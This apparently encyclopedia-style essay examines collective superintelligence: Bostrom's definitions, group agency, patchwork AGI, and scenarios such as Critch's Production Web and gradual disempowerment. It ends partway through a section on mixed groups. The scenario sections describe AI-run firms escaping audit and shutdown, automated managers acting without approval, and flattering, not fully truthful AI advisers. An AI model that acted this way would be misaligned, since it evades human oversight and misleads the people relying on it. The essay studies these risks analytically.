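# Collective superintelligence as a risk: opacity and control in organisations of people and machines

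## What is a collective superintelligence, and what did Bostrom say about it?

Collective superintelligence is a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014). It means a system of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Bostrom's possible routes to superintelligence include networks and organisations that link people with one another and with machines, though most of the book concerns a single machine that outthinks humanity. These collectives raise their own safety problem, because the whole might become powerful, hard to understand and hard to control even if people understand each member and each member behaves well.

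A bank's lending gives a small, everyday version of the problem. Suppose a baker applies for a loan. Scoring software estimates the chance of default from the records of earlier borrowers. An AI agent, meaning an AI model that pursues a task over many steps and can use tools and send messages, collects the baker's accounts and tax filings and writes a one-page summary. A loan officer reads the score and the summary and recommends a refusal, partly because head office wants less lending to food businesses this year, and a manager signs. The bank has refused the loan, yet nobody in it took that decision alone. People and machines whose joint work yields decisions of this sort form a composite system. Each person, model or program inside it is a component. (Several AI agents with different roles that communicate and work towards one goal form an AI organisation, which may have no people in it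 at all.)

Now the baker asks why. The officer can point to the score and the summary. The engineers can explain the scoring formula, but not how much weight the officer gave the score. The summary left out that the baker's one late payment followed a flood, and nobody at the bank knows about the omission. This is opacity, which means that neither insiders nor outsiders can trace why a system decided as it did. Control is the ability of those responsible for a system to foresee, correct and stop what it does. Opacity and a lack of control can occur separately. The directors could halt all lending tomorrow without understanding a single refusal, and a bank might document every step of a process that no one has the authority to change. Both problems can also occur when no part is faulty. Every component in the story may be in alignment, which means that its behaviour agrees with the standards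 its makers or overseers set for it, as when the agent produced the one page its makers asked for.

The bank also has some degree of collective intelligence, which is a group's ability to solve problems or make decisions across many tasks, measured for the group as a whole and not for its members. Bostrom was interested in how far that ability could grow.

### Three forms of superintelligence

In chapter 2, Bostrom gives a working definition of superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The definition applies whatever the intellect is made of. In chapter 3, he distinguishes three forms of superintelligence.

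Bostrom describes a speed superintelligence as one that does everything a human intellect can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. His example is a whole brain emulation, a working software copy of a human brain. At ten thousand times normal speed, he writes, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter, surpassing people by at least as much as people surpass elephants or chimpanzees.

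Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose performance "across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". The EA Forum's reference entry *Collective superintelligence* repeats his wording almost unchanged. By "intellects" Bostrom means autonomous agents such as people, so one brain emulation spread over a thousand processors would be a fast mind rather than a group.

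In Bostrom's account, collectives do best on problems that split into parts which different members can solve in parallel and check separately, such as building a space shuttle or running a chain of hamburger restaurants. They do worse when the parts depend on each other and cannot be verified separately. He suggests that an office building full of hack writers would not produce *In Search of Lost Time*. Some problems might therefore stay out of reach for a loosely organised collective of any size, unless it first raised its own intelligence.

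A collective can be enhanced by adding more or better members, or by organising them better. To show how much numbers alone might achieve, Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our present technology for communication and coordination but a million times our population, or seven quadrillion people. If one person in ten billion has the talent of a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once, and its civilisation invents things very quickly. He calls this a loosely integrated collective superintelligence. Its inhabitants remain separate minds who read one another's papers. If they gradually improved their means of working together, the collective might at some point become a unified intellect, "a single large 'mind'", and could then count as a quality superintelligence as well. Bostrom means this functionally and sets aside whether such a mind would be conscious.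 In the bank example, branches that lend independently are loosely integrated, and the bank would be somewhat more tightly integrated if every loan drew at once on what every branch knew.

A member of an online reading group objected to the MegaEarth thought experiment in 2014, in the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, the group's post on this chapter. The commenter reported counting significant advances in science and technology on four lists and finding that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists grew roughly as fast, so total recognised output stayed about flat. The commenter blamed organisation, arguing that researchers in a field have limited attention and most papers go unread. If that is right, MegaEarth with Earth's present institutions would gain far less from its 700,000 geniuses than Bostrom supposes. Others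 replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. One, a graphene researcher, described how each experiment in the field had to be much harder than the last. Another participant pointed out that the counts can't show which explanation is correct, and the commenter did not post the data in the thread. Still, the thought experiment has a real gap, because it holds coordination fixed and assumes that output grows anyway.

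None of the three forms implies good judgement. Bostrom says that a society with more collective intelligence need not be better off, or even wiser, where wisdom means getting the important things approximately right. He imagines an organisation of very efficiently coordinated knowledge workers who can run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology. It neglects precautions against existential risks, grows explosively for a short time and collapses. If it were capable enough, it would still be a collective superintelligence. The example matters for any argument about risk because it separates how powerful a composite system is from how well it uses that power.

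### Do corporations already qualify?

Bostrom lists firms, work teams, academic communities, countries and humankind as a whole among existing collective intelligences. To be a collective *super*intelligence, one of them would have to vastly outperform "any current cognitive system", which he says includes current collectives. A firm would have to outperform other firms, states and the scientific community, all by a vast margin. Nothing that existed when he wrote could have qualified, since it would have had to outperform itself. He adds that neither a better format for conferences nor a 50% increase in world population would come close to being enough.

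One problem with Bostrom's definition is that it sets the threshold relative to performance in the early twenty-first century. He concedes that, against a Pleistocene baseline, present-day humanity could already count as approaching superintelligence. Population has grown at least a thousandfold since then, and spoken language, writing and printing may each have given a boost of the required size. He adds in a note that the internet seems not to have done so yet. A future organisation might therefore count as a collective superintelligence just by keeping pace with its contemporaries, if they had all advanced far enough beyond today's baseline. Nobody has a test of performance across "many very general domains" that would show when this had happened.

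A second ambiguity is that, at the start of the same chapter, Bostrom describes superintelligence as intellects that greatly outperform the best current human *minds* across many very general domains. By that description, a large corporation is at least a candidate. A good part of the dispute over corporations comes from people not saying which of the two standards they are using.

*Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, by the research organisation AI Impacts, collects much of the material for the favourable case. A hospital, for example, treats more kinds of illness than any doctor in it could. Groups gain by adding up labour, by specialising, by teaching members what others have already worked out, and by averaging estimates so that random errors cancel. They also catch mistakes. In a 1932 experiment, Shaw gave reasoning problems to individuals and to groups of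 four, and the groups succeeded much more often. On two problems that nobody solved, the suggestions that groups rejected were mostly wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer had rejected them. Taylor and Faust found in 1952 that groups beat individuals at a version of twenty questions, but that groups of four did no better than pairs. Studies of two or four people are weak evidence about a company of a hundred thousand, and AI Impacts leaves open whether large organisations fall short of a single person on some measures.

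*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, a forum post, starts from the familiar argument that a sufficiently superhuman machine would enhance itself until it became a resource-hungry superintelligence. It then considers whether the same process occurs in organisations. Bostrom came close to this idea in an endnote, where he mentions the proposal to regard corporations, governments and churches as artificial agents. He remarks that they are clearly powerful and successful, though their capabilities and internal states differ from those of humans.

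By contrast, AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, describes corporations as superintelligent only in a limited sense. They are strong examples of collective intelligence, able to design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, but they lack the other two forms, speed and quality. No number of employees could write an operating system in one minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity, as Einstein did. *Superintelligence 5* adds that companies and governments are slower than their own members. If someone steals chewing gum from a Target store, an employee can react at once, but with only one person's intelligence. Any intelligence the organisation adds comes from procedures and incentives that its staff may have spent months or years setting up.

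A reader of the AISafety.info article replied that it had failed to distinguish minds working in parallel without contact from organised minds. The reader suggested that clever enough organisation might let many minds reproduce the workings of a greater mind and so gain depth or even speed. The reader offered no example, but the possibility is close to what Bostrom says about tight integration.

The most demanding objection comes from a comment on the AI Impacts page. A grandmaster playing a modern chess program should expect it to make no mistake that the grandmaster can recognise, and should conclude that an odd-looking move is good. The commenter calls this instrumental efficiency and holds that a superintelligence would have it relative to all of humanity, across the whole real world. Corporations plainly lack this property, since their share prices often jump when they dismiss a chief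 executive or abandon a policy that outsiders had recognised as an error for years. If corporations had it, anyone could get the best nuclear plant design that humans can imagine by paying for it under a well-drafted contract.

That is a good argument against treating a corporation as an infallible strategist, but its test is stricter than Bostrom's. His imagined organisation of knowledge workers gets a few key questions "entirely wrong" and still counts as a collective superintelligence. A reply on the same page argues that efficiency is relative. Even if no corporation is efficient compared with the best human institutions, people have often tried to constrain in advance a body that would later outmatch them, and those attempts are worth studying whatever we call the body.

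Today's corporations are not collective superintelligences by Bostrom's definition, largely because of how he set the threshold. They far outperform individuals on work that divides well, but they are slower and perhaps worse at deep insight. Whether they qualify matters rather little for the question of risk, because a lender or an army well below the threshold can do great damage, and for reasons nobody can reconstruct.

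### Networks and organisations as a route

Bostrom gives this route about a page and a half in chapter 2. The idea is that a system of individuals, suitably networked and organised, might become superintelligent even though no individual in it does. On his account, a collective's intelligence is limited by its members' abilities, the effort and expense of passing relevant information between them, and the distortions that pervade human organisations. Easier and cheaper communication makes larger and denser organisations feasible. Reducing the distortions would also help. He lists status games, mission creep, the concealment or falsification of information, and other agency problems, in which people who act for an organisation serve their own ends.

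Bostrom suggests several improvements. Subsidised prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts, might reward truth-seeking. Reliable lie detectors would make deception harder, and detectors of *self*-deception might help even more. Track records would become easier to look up. He notes in passing that automated analysis of large amounts of personal data would have sinister as well as benign uses.

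Bostrom thought that better networks and organisations might produce weakly superintelligent forms of collective intelligence in the long run. More probably, they would play a supporting role by raising humanity's capacity to solve problems, including the problem of building other kinds of superintelligence. In chapter 5 he adds that reaching collective superintelligence by this route would involve much of the world economy. In the comments on *SRG 4*, the reading group's post for chapter 2, members disagreed about how intelligent organisations could become. One thought they probably could not become much more intelligent than they already were. Another answered that a team of people with better and better AI has no upper limit. The reply was that most of the superintelligence would then belong to the AI. The second reader said people would still supply initiative and creativity, and would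 cover domains where the machine was weak. If so, the value of the mixed system depends on how long those weaknesses last.

In chapter 11, Bostrom gives a reason to think that firms or states with machine members could grow larger than they do now. Large human organisations lose much of their advantage because their members pursue private interests. This loss would shrink if designers could give many digital agents the same final goal.

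The older idea of a network that becomes a mind belongs to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In the 1993 essay that made the phrase "technological singularity" famous, Vinge suggested that large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a superhumanly intelligent entity. Bostrom takes this up and asks whether the internet could become a "virtual skull" for a unified intellect. A sudden accident seems incredible to him. He finds it more plausible that many people would improve search, data formats, software agents and the protocols between them over many years, until one last ingredient set the whole thing off. At that point, he says, the story merges with the ordinary route through artificial intelligence. (Patchwork AGI, general intelligence that arises from a network of narrower agents, is a later relative.)

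Vinge returned to the subject in notes for a talk in 2012, two years before Bostrom's book. He thought the combination of computer networks and humanity was by then the path most obviously succeeding, and he proposed classifying the resulting "group minds" almost as a naturalist would. Some are built from the top down and others grow from below. They may have two members or seven billion, last for seconds or indefinitely, and respond within microseconds or days. Under governance, Vinge lists emergent, democratic and charismatic forms, commercial services, puppetry, where one group runs another, and finally "opaque".

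Vinge was on the whole an enthusiast, and thought that a broad, good-natured public mind might be the best defence against people who use technology to destroy. The same notes also list dangers. Members could come to depend on the system so heavily that losing it would be a disaster, and they could hand over their moral responsibility along with their decisions. His sharpest warning is that a government might encourage a huge nationalistic group mind and then lose control of the policies it had started, as the group took them further. This loss of control over a composite system would not require any member to have superhuman intelligence.

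### Motives, control and opacity in Bostrom's text

Bostrom discusses how a composite system behaves most directly in chapter 12, under institution design. Some intelligent systems, such as firms and states, have parts that are themselves agents. He says that for some purposes these systems can be viewed as agents in their own right, an idea philosophers discuss as group agency. Such a system's motivations depend on the motives of its parts and on how those parts are organised. A group under a strong dictator may act as if it had the dictator's will, and a democracy may sometimes act on something like an average of its members' wills. Under other arrangements, the group's behaviour is not a simple function of what its members want. He imagines a totalitarian state that every citizen hates but that survives because its machinery keeps them from coordinating a revolt, and each of them would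 do worse by rebelling alone than by complying.

The idea that a whole can go wrong while its parts mean well therefore has a basis in the book, but Bostrom uses it to suggest how to make a system safer. If organisation shapes motives, designers can use organisation to improve safety. They could start with well-motivated agents, enhance a few, and have a panel of unenhanced agents examine the result before enhancing any others. They could also arrange overseers in layers, with people at the top and each layer able to pause, delete or restore the agents below. Suppose each layer has half as many agents as the layer it watches. For *N* workers, there would be *N*/2 + *N*/4 + *N*/8 + … overseers, which never exceeds *N*. Supervision would therefore at most double the computing needed, however many layers there are.

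Bostrom is unsure how well this would work. The panel can validate its tests only on existing abilities, but must then apply those tests to new ones. Artificial agents may have simpler and more explicit motives than people, which would help, but they may also lack the fear, pride and attachment that make people predictable. He also thinks checks and balances could reduce safety, because they add parts and complexity that create new ways for things to go wrong.

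Opacity plays almost no part in Bostrom's account. In chapter 2, he argues that an organisation would think better without the concealment and falsification of information. The danger in chapter 12 is that enhancement corrupts an agent's motives without anybody noticing, which is a failure to see into one component of the system. The overseers in his model can record everything their subordinates do and may even listen to their inner monologues. He does not ask whether someone who could see all of that could explain why the system as a whole had reached a decision.

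He comes closest in chapter 1, in a box on the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs selling to one another helped drive US markets down within minutes. One lesson he draws is that simple components can interact to produce complicated and unexpected effects. Another is that risks can build up unseen until something goes wrong, and sometimes stay unseen afterwards. But he calls the episode a digression, because the programs were not particularly intelligent and the threat they posed was fundamentally different from the one his book is about.

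Vinge used the word "opaque" earlier, but in a narrower sense. The examples in the notes are networks whose members do not know that they belong, and secret societies organised in cells. In these examples, the membership and leadership are hidden. But a bank that publishes its staff list and chain of command can still be unable to explain a refusal.

Early readers did not supply the missing argument either. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, Brundage (2015) names "vast networks of humans and machines" among the routes to superintelligence but does not ask whether anyone could understand them. The reading group was more concerned with how clever organisations could become. AI Impacts did consider control, and asked how closely governing an institution resembles aligning a powerful AI. It warns that the comparison has limits, because a fence that holds people will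 not hold software. One question it leaves for further research is whether people can control a group only by limiting its intelligence, or whether some methods keep working as the group grows smarter.

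## Can a group of people and machines be an agent, and does the danger depend on it?

Bostrom allowed that people can, for some purposes, view a firm or a state as an agent. Some philosophers think certain organised groups really are agents. If the bank that refused the baker is an agent, it might pursue something that nobody in it wants, and the usual worries about a machine with the wrong goals would apply to it too. Other writers describe catastrophes in which a composite system does the damage without being an agent.

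### What makes a group an agent

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List (2021) builds on earlier work with Philip Pettit and sets three conditions for agency. An agent has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs. It has states that encode how it would like things to be, which serve as its goals. It can also act on its surroundings to pursue those goals, guided by those beliefs. In List's example, someone wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen, and goes there to get it.

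A group agent is a group that holds beliefs and goals of its own, and acts on them, in a way not reducible to any one member. It doesn't need a brain to do this. A bank's files and forecasts record what it takes to be true of borrowers and markets, its lending targets set its goals, and it acts on both through contracts and payments. Many groups are not agents in this sense. List excludes the pedestrians on a street, and also workers on strike and villagers who work together to provide a public good, because in those cases the individuals are still the ones acting, even if they share an intention. Members of a group agent don't have to agree with each other, so a firm can behave like an agent as a whole even while its directors fight over its direction.

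List argues that if the best theory of a group's behaviour has to attribute beliefs and goals to the group itself, we have a provisional reason to think that the group literally has them. Economists explain what firms do with the same rational-actor models that they apply to people, and political scientists modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. Physicists accept electromagnetic fields on similar grounds. The philosopher Daniel Dennett counts anything as an agent if treating it as one makes its behaviour usefully predictable. For List, this predictive success is only evidence that the three conditions for agency hold.

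All of this depends on the claim that explanations in terms of individuals leave something out. Voting provides the clearest argument for that claim.

### The discursive dilemma

Suppose the baker applies again, and this time the bank gives the decision to a panel of two loan officers and the scoring model. Bank policy is to grant a loan if and only if the applicant has both enough income and enough collateral, meaning property the bank can seize if the applicant stops paying. The panel divides as follows.

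| | Enough income? | Enough collateral? | Grant the loan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First officer | yes | yes | yes |
| Second officer | yes | no | no |
| Scoring model | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member's row is consistent, but the majority's row is not. Two of the three members think the baker has enough income and two think the baker has enough collateral, but only one would grant the loan. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed the pattern in courts, where three judges might have to decide whether a contract was valid and whether the defendant broke it.

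If the bank counts votes on the loan itself, the baker gets nothing. If it counts votes on income and on collateral and lets those results decide the loan, the same opinions get the baker the money. List and Pettit also give a more extreme example. Three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do it only if the danger is serious, the guard works and the sacrifice is bearable. Each doubts a different one of these points, so all three oppose the plan. Yet every point has a two-thirds majority, so a company that voted point by point would adopt a plan that every member rejects.

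It follows that nobody can infer the group's view on a question from its members' views on that question alone. Suppose the bank votes on income and collateral separately, and a second baker applies. The first officer again says yes to everything, but the second officer and the scoring model now rate both the income and the collateral as too low. As before, one member is in favour of the loan and two are against, but this time the bank refuses it. An auditor who knew only what each member thought about each loan could not tell the two cases apart. *Group agency and supervenience*, another paper by List and Pettit, says that the group's judgments depend on the members' judgments "set by set" and not "proposition by proposition", meaning that the outcome is fixed by the members' judgments on all the questions taken together.

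A cleverer voting rule will not help, because List and Pettit prove that no rule can meet four modest conditions at once. The rule must work for any consistent and complete set of opinions that each member might hold. It must give each member equal weight. It must decide every question in the same way, based only on what members think about that question. And the group's resulting opinions must be complete, must not contradict each other, and must include whatever follows from them.

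The baker's case is enough to show why. If members count equally and every question gets the same treatment, only the number of members who support a claim can matter. The claim that the baker has enough income has two supporters, and so does the claim that the baker has enough collateral. The claim that the baker does not have both also has two, the second officer and the scoring model. If two supporters are enough, the bank accepts all three claims, which cannot all be true. If two are not enough, the bank does not accept that the baker does not have both. Since it must take some view, it has to accept that the baker has both, and therefore that the baker has enough income. But this last claim has only two supporters, so the bank cannot accept it.

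Every way for the bank to avoid contradiction has a drawback. With three linked questions, it could require a majority of more than two thirds, but on a panel of three that means unanimity, and the bank would then have no view on the baker. It could let one member decide and ignore what the others know. Or it could give some questions priority over others, as it does when it lets income and collateral settle the loan. List and Pettit prefer this last kind of solution, although it means the group sometimes holds a view that most of its members reject.

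The proof also holds when one of the voters is a program, provided the program's answers are consistent. But it assumes yes-or-no judgments, and List and Pettit set degrees of confidence aside. A real lender that feeds a probability of default into a weighted formula does not face the dilemma in this form.

### Corporations as artificial intelligence on social hardware

List draws a parallel between group agents and AI systems. Both can be goal-directed agents distinct from any individual human, and both can make high-stakes decisions. He suggests that a group agent is a special case of artificial intelligence, one that runs on social instead of electronic hardware. Brains are a third, biological kind of hardware. List expects the boundaries between the three to blur as technology becomes part of social systems, as it has in the bank.

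The parallel matters most to him when something goes wrong. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel in 1987, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found the company careless from top to bottom, but the law held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the harm. Philosophers call this shortfall a responsibility gap. List expects AI systems to produce gaps of the same sort, in some cases even when developers, owners and operators have all been diligent. (His proposals for closing them belong with the design of institutions.)

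He also acknowledges that people make up a group agent, so its attitudes depend on theirs, whereas the designers of an AI system only cause it to have the features it has. The bank combines both. Its officers are part of it, while the engineers behind the scoring model may work for another company and never hear of the baker. As software takes over officers' jobs, fewer of the people who shape the bank's decisions take part in making them.

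### Is group agency only a manner of speaking?

When someone says that Microsoft intends to raise its profits, this may be shorthand for what its managers and shareholders intend. List answers with the argument from explanation, which critics have attacked where it relies on the dilemma. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that List and Pettit's later book, *Group Agency*, draws a conclusion that does not follow from its premises. The book's premises are that a group must often believe what few of its members believe, and that the group's view on one question often depends on the members' views on other questions. It concludes that facts about the group are not readily reducible to facts about its members, and that nobody can predict the facts about the group from those about the members.

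The bank's panel supports the critique. Anyone who knows the rule and the six votes on income and collateral can predict the bank's decision with certainty. The panel becomes opaque only if the bank discards those votes and keeps only the verdict, or if the decision rests on so many small judgments that no one ever wrote them down. So the dilemma shows that a group can hold a view that few or none of its members share, but not that the view is mysterious.

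Members can also game the procedure. Suppose that the second officer wants the loan refused and knows that the bank will vote point by point. By falsely saying that the income is too low, the officer turns a two-to-one majority for the baker on that point into a two-to-one majority against. The loan is then refused because one officer lied, but somebody who studied only the bank's official judgments would see an institution reasoning soundly from its beliefs about income. This seriously weakens the claim that the group's own reasoning explains what it does, at least wherever members care about the result. The group-level account still works well for questions such as whether a firm will raise its prices when its costs go up, which can be predicted without reading the minutes of a board meeting.

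A more radical objection comes from sociology and anthropology. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, argue that agency is something people attribute to one another and to things, rather than a property that an individual thing has in some quantity. The attribution varies with the observer and the setting. In a study they cite, some people came to regard a chatbot as an agent and others did not. On this view, we should ask who treats the bank as an agent, under what conditions, and who gains, rather than whether the bank really is one. Timaite and Castelle are thinking mainly of AI companies, which have an incentive to present their products as agents because blame can then fall on the product. A bank that tells the baker "the system declined you" would be shifting blame in much the same way.

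List would probably reply that an explanation can be correct regardless of who accepts it. Both sides accept, though, that the bank refused the loan and that the ferry sank. A composite system is equally able to do harm whichever side is right. But the answer does affect where people should look for the cause, and writers on catastrophic risk have looked in three quite different places.

### A composite with aims of its own

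If some firms and states are agents, one danger is that a capable one pursues the wrong goal, which resembles the danger that most of Bostrom's book is about. Such an agent would work around obstacles. If a regulator closed one line of a firm's business, people and programs throughout the firm would shift to another that served the same target. A new chief executive would change little if the targets, bonuses and software stayed in place. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, suggests that AI agents could also form group agents, much as people form corporations, with beliefs and goals that differ from those of the members.

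The discursive dilemma supports this only modestly. It explains how a group can reach a single judgment that no member shares, but a catastrophe of this kind would need a goal that no member shares and that stays stable over thousands of decisions. List's ferry company does not fit this description either, because it was careless rather than aiming to sink a ship, and a system can be careless without having a dangerous goal. Agency is also somewhat reassuring, because a company with goals has things to lose, such as its assets and operating licence, and outsiders can use these to put pressure on it.

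### General ability spread over a network

Tomašev and colleagues are more concerned with a network's potential abilities than with its goals. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system that can perform any task people routinely perform. Most safety methods assume that one developer will build AGI as a single system and can test and correct it before release. The patchwork AGI hypothesis is that general ability may appear first across a network of narrower agents with complementary skills.

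They illustrate this with a financial report. One agent divides up the request. A second searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts revenue and income from the filings, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trend. The first agent then assembles the answer. The network can produce a financial analysis although none of its members can. If agents were free to find and hire one another, and worked together like this on enough kinds of work, the network might be able to do everything that a general intelligence could do.

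The argument for expecting this is largely economic. A top model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper specialists, and a market develops for routing work between them. Common standards for exchanging messages and using tools make each new connection easier. The network will stay sparse if connecting agents and fitting them into existing work remains expensive, but if that cost falls close to zero, the network could become dense faster than anyone builds safeguards. The change might also come suddenly, when somebody introduces a better coordinating program that gets more out of agents already in use. The network may not even need a coordinator, since agents could borrow or buy skills from each other.

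People can be part of the patchwork. Tomašev and colleagues concede that this threatens to make the idea trivial, because almost any network with a capable person at its centre has general ability. They therefore ask who sets the objectives. If the AI agents choose the goals, coordinate the work and give people only narrow expert or physical tasks, Tomašev and colleagues count the whole as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. In the bank, the test would be whether the loan officer decides what the software investigates or the software sends the officer to photograph the baker's ovens.

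A company that trains a single model can run it through standard tests, but no one owns the whole of a network, and it may cross the threshold at no clear moment. Tomašev and colleagues propose that observers look for networks that routinely solve tasks beyond any member, over a wide enough range of mental work. That would mean tracking the hardest tasks that the best teams of agents can complete and measuring how often new combinations of agents produce new kinds of ability. Observers would also map who communicates with whom, to see whether stable, heavily used clusters, or "intelligence cores", are forming. If general ability builds up continuously, a threshold will be little use, and observers would have to follow the rate of growth.

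These are sensible signs, but checking for any of them requires seeing the traffic between agents that belong to many competing companies, and so far nobody can. The main sign, that a network can do what its best member cannot, also depends on how much single models can do, and they have become much broader since the paper appeared in December 2025. The more a single model can do alone, the less of a network's general ability will come from the patchwork. This weakens the economic argument less, because a cheap specialist remains attractive however good the expensive generalist becomes.

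It is also unclear whether a patchwork AGI would be an agent. Tomašev and colleagues say it could be a tightly organised group that acts as one, such as a fully automated firm, or a looser system that resembles a market. At one point they describe AGI as a "state of affairs" in a mature economy of agents. A market can price wheat better than any trader can without having that as a goal. A system that is not an agent could still cause harm if the agents within it collude, or if each does its own part well but their actions clash.

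Tomašev and colleagues were writing about a future network. In October 2026 the American research organisation RAND published a perspective arguing that a distributed superintelligence is already here. RAND argues that AI's power comes only partly from intelligence. Software also spreads and runs fast, stores a great deal and costs almost nothing to copy, and these properties amplify ordinary intelligence. As millions of models and agents multiply and coordinate, according to RAND, the ecosystem gains capabilities that no single model has.

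Bostrom's definition is much stricter, because the system must vastly outperform existing collectives too. RAND compares the ecosystem with single models, and by that standard the baker's bank would also qualify, since it can do many things that none of its employees can. One could try to defend the claim by comparing humanity and its AI systems in 2026 with humanity in 2014, which is Bostrom's own baseline. Even then, the lead would have to extend across very general domains, including politics and institutions. It is also doubtful whether the ecosystem is a single system, because millions of agents that serve different users, often at cross purposes, are more like an economy than a team.

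RAND warns governments that rules aimed at a few leading laboratories will miss open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the agents that people build on them. That warning still applies whether or not Bostrom's term fits the system as a whole.

### Catastrophe without an agent

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a 2021 essay, the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes disasters that need neither a group agent nor a general intelligence. He starts with a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them is distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler soon catches up. The person at the front may change several times. The walk is robust because it survives interference with any one member, and agent-agnostic because it does not matter who plays which part. It can even be easier to talk the whole group out of going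 than to talk one person out of it.

Critch then tells a story called the Production Web. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning, and competing companies turn it into software that reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can run their staff directly. Firms without it begin to lose business, so firms in nearly every industry adopt it, and some replace their chief executives with it. The most automated companies, in fields like construction, materials and utilities, negotiate with each other faster than human managers could. Together with robotic manufacturers, they form a web that needs nothing from outside. One company adds software that improves the management software. Within a few years nearly all the human workers have accepted very generous terms to leave.

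Up to this point most people in the story are better off, since goods are plentiful and cheap. But the companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so auditors can no longer follow the companies' activities by tracing payments. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Prosecutors cannot show any harm, because competition law judges harm by its effect on consumers, and consumers are doing well. By the time people agree that the companies are working against humanity's long-term interests, everyone depends on the companies' facilities and nobody can shut them down. The machines do not need farmland, drinking water or oxygen as people do, and these gradually run out.

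Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies are doing. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies and their economies boom, while stricter countries follow or fall behind. Every version ends the same way, which Critch explains by arguing that competitive pressure works as a control loop, like a thermostat, by weeding out slower producers whoever they are. He declines to call the process an agent because he thinks the word would confuse more than it explained. It would also make it harder to see that there are two possible remedies, making each AI system care about human survival and easing the competition. Critch thinks both are probably necessary.

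The story is weak where Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters left over from early training. If so, the management software was misaligned from the start, and the story does not show good parts making a bad whole. A more careful version would have each board tell a faithful automated manager to stop asking for approval, because rival boards have done so and delay is expensive. The manager obeys, and makes a few decisions that the board would have made differently. Suppose that each decision independently has a 99.99% chance of matching what the board would have wanted. After a million decisions, about a hundred will not match. These errors would be disastrous if competition kept pushing them towards greater output, but not if they were random.

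Kulveit and colleagues made a related argument in 2025, which they called "gradual disempowerment". Economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to run them. As AI takes over the work, that dependence fades. In the economy, people lose their wages and their say in decisions. Machines come to produce most of the culture people consume, and the state becomes efficient but stops answering to its citizens. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) explains why there may be no moment at which anybody could object. Humanity has no central authority, no stated objectives and no designed control loop. It can lose control as local decisions to delegate accumulate, many of them quite rational.

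The main reply, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, is that convincing versions of the story either assume misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few people. Wages may vanish, but the people who own capital would still receive the income from it, and governments could tax whatever the machines earn. AI may produce most of the culture, but people would still decide what sells if they hold the money. The few politicians and executives at the top would have good reason to ask a truthful AI adviser whether they were about to lose control, and to act on the answer. The notes estimate that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. They add that a slow problem leaves time to respond.

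Defenders of the argument answer with a simple model in which two teams of people and AI compete, and each week the more powerful team survives. One team tells its AI to maximise the team's power. The other tells its AI to do the same while making sure that people stay in charge. The first team wins, and its people are no longer in charge. This conclusion follows from the model, but the model assumes that keeping people in charge makes a team decisively weaker and that the weaker team does not survive. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions the first assumption, because an owner can let an AI run a business without supervision and still collect the profits. On this view, what matters is who gets to spend the money, and handing decisions to a well-aligned AI could be good.

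Yet the same notes also make the best case they can for the other side, and their author found it more persuasive than expected. In this scenario, about twenty leading AI companies compete, and hundreds of smaller ones adapt their models for sale. The AI systems do not seek power, but they are not fully truthful either. Customers prefer products that flatter them and play down distant risks. Those who insist on honest advice become a shrinking minority, and people adopt beliefs that excuse what they are already doing. Truthful advisers cannot help people who do not want to hear from them, so the strength of the reply depends on whether those at the top would really want the truth and could act on it together.

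Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on other grounds. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline. In their account, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička finds this implausible because people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. Borrowing an image from a historian of war, he says that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. He expects trends to stall, split or reverse, and he thinks that expectation alone of very powerful AI could set off an upheaval before the technology arrives.

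This is a good reason not to read such stories as forecasts, but a weaker reason to feel reassured. In one of Critch's versions, governments do resist, but the strict ones lose ground to the lax ones until a shutdown would mean civil war. Jedlička does not promise that resistance would go well either, and thinks the most consequential disruptions might come from the conflict itself.

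## Do mixed groups outperform their best members?

Critch's automated companies and the patchwork AGI that Tomašev and colleagues describe are dangerous partly because they are so capable. If combining people and machines added little capability, a composite system could still be opaque, but it would be only about as powerful as its strongest component. Most of the worry would then be the older one about single powerful models.

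The answer depends on the comparison. A group can outperform its average member but still do worse than its best one. A group of ten can also outperform its best member only because it had ten attempts at the problem, in which case ten people working separately might have done as well.

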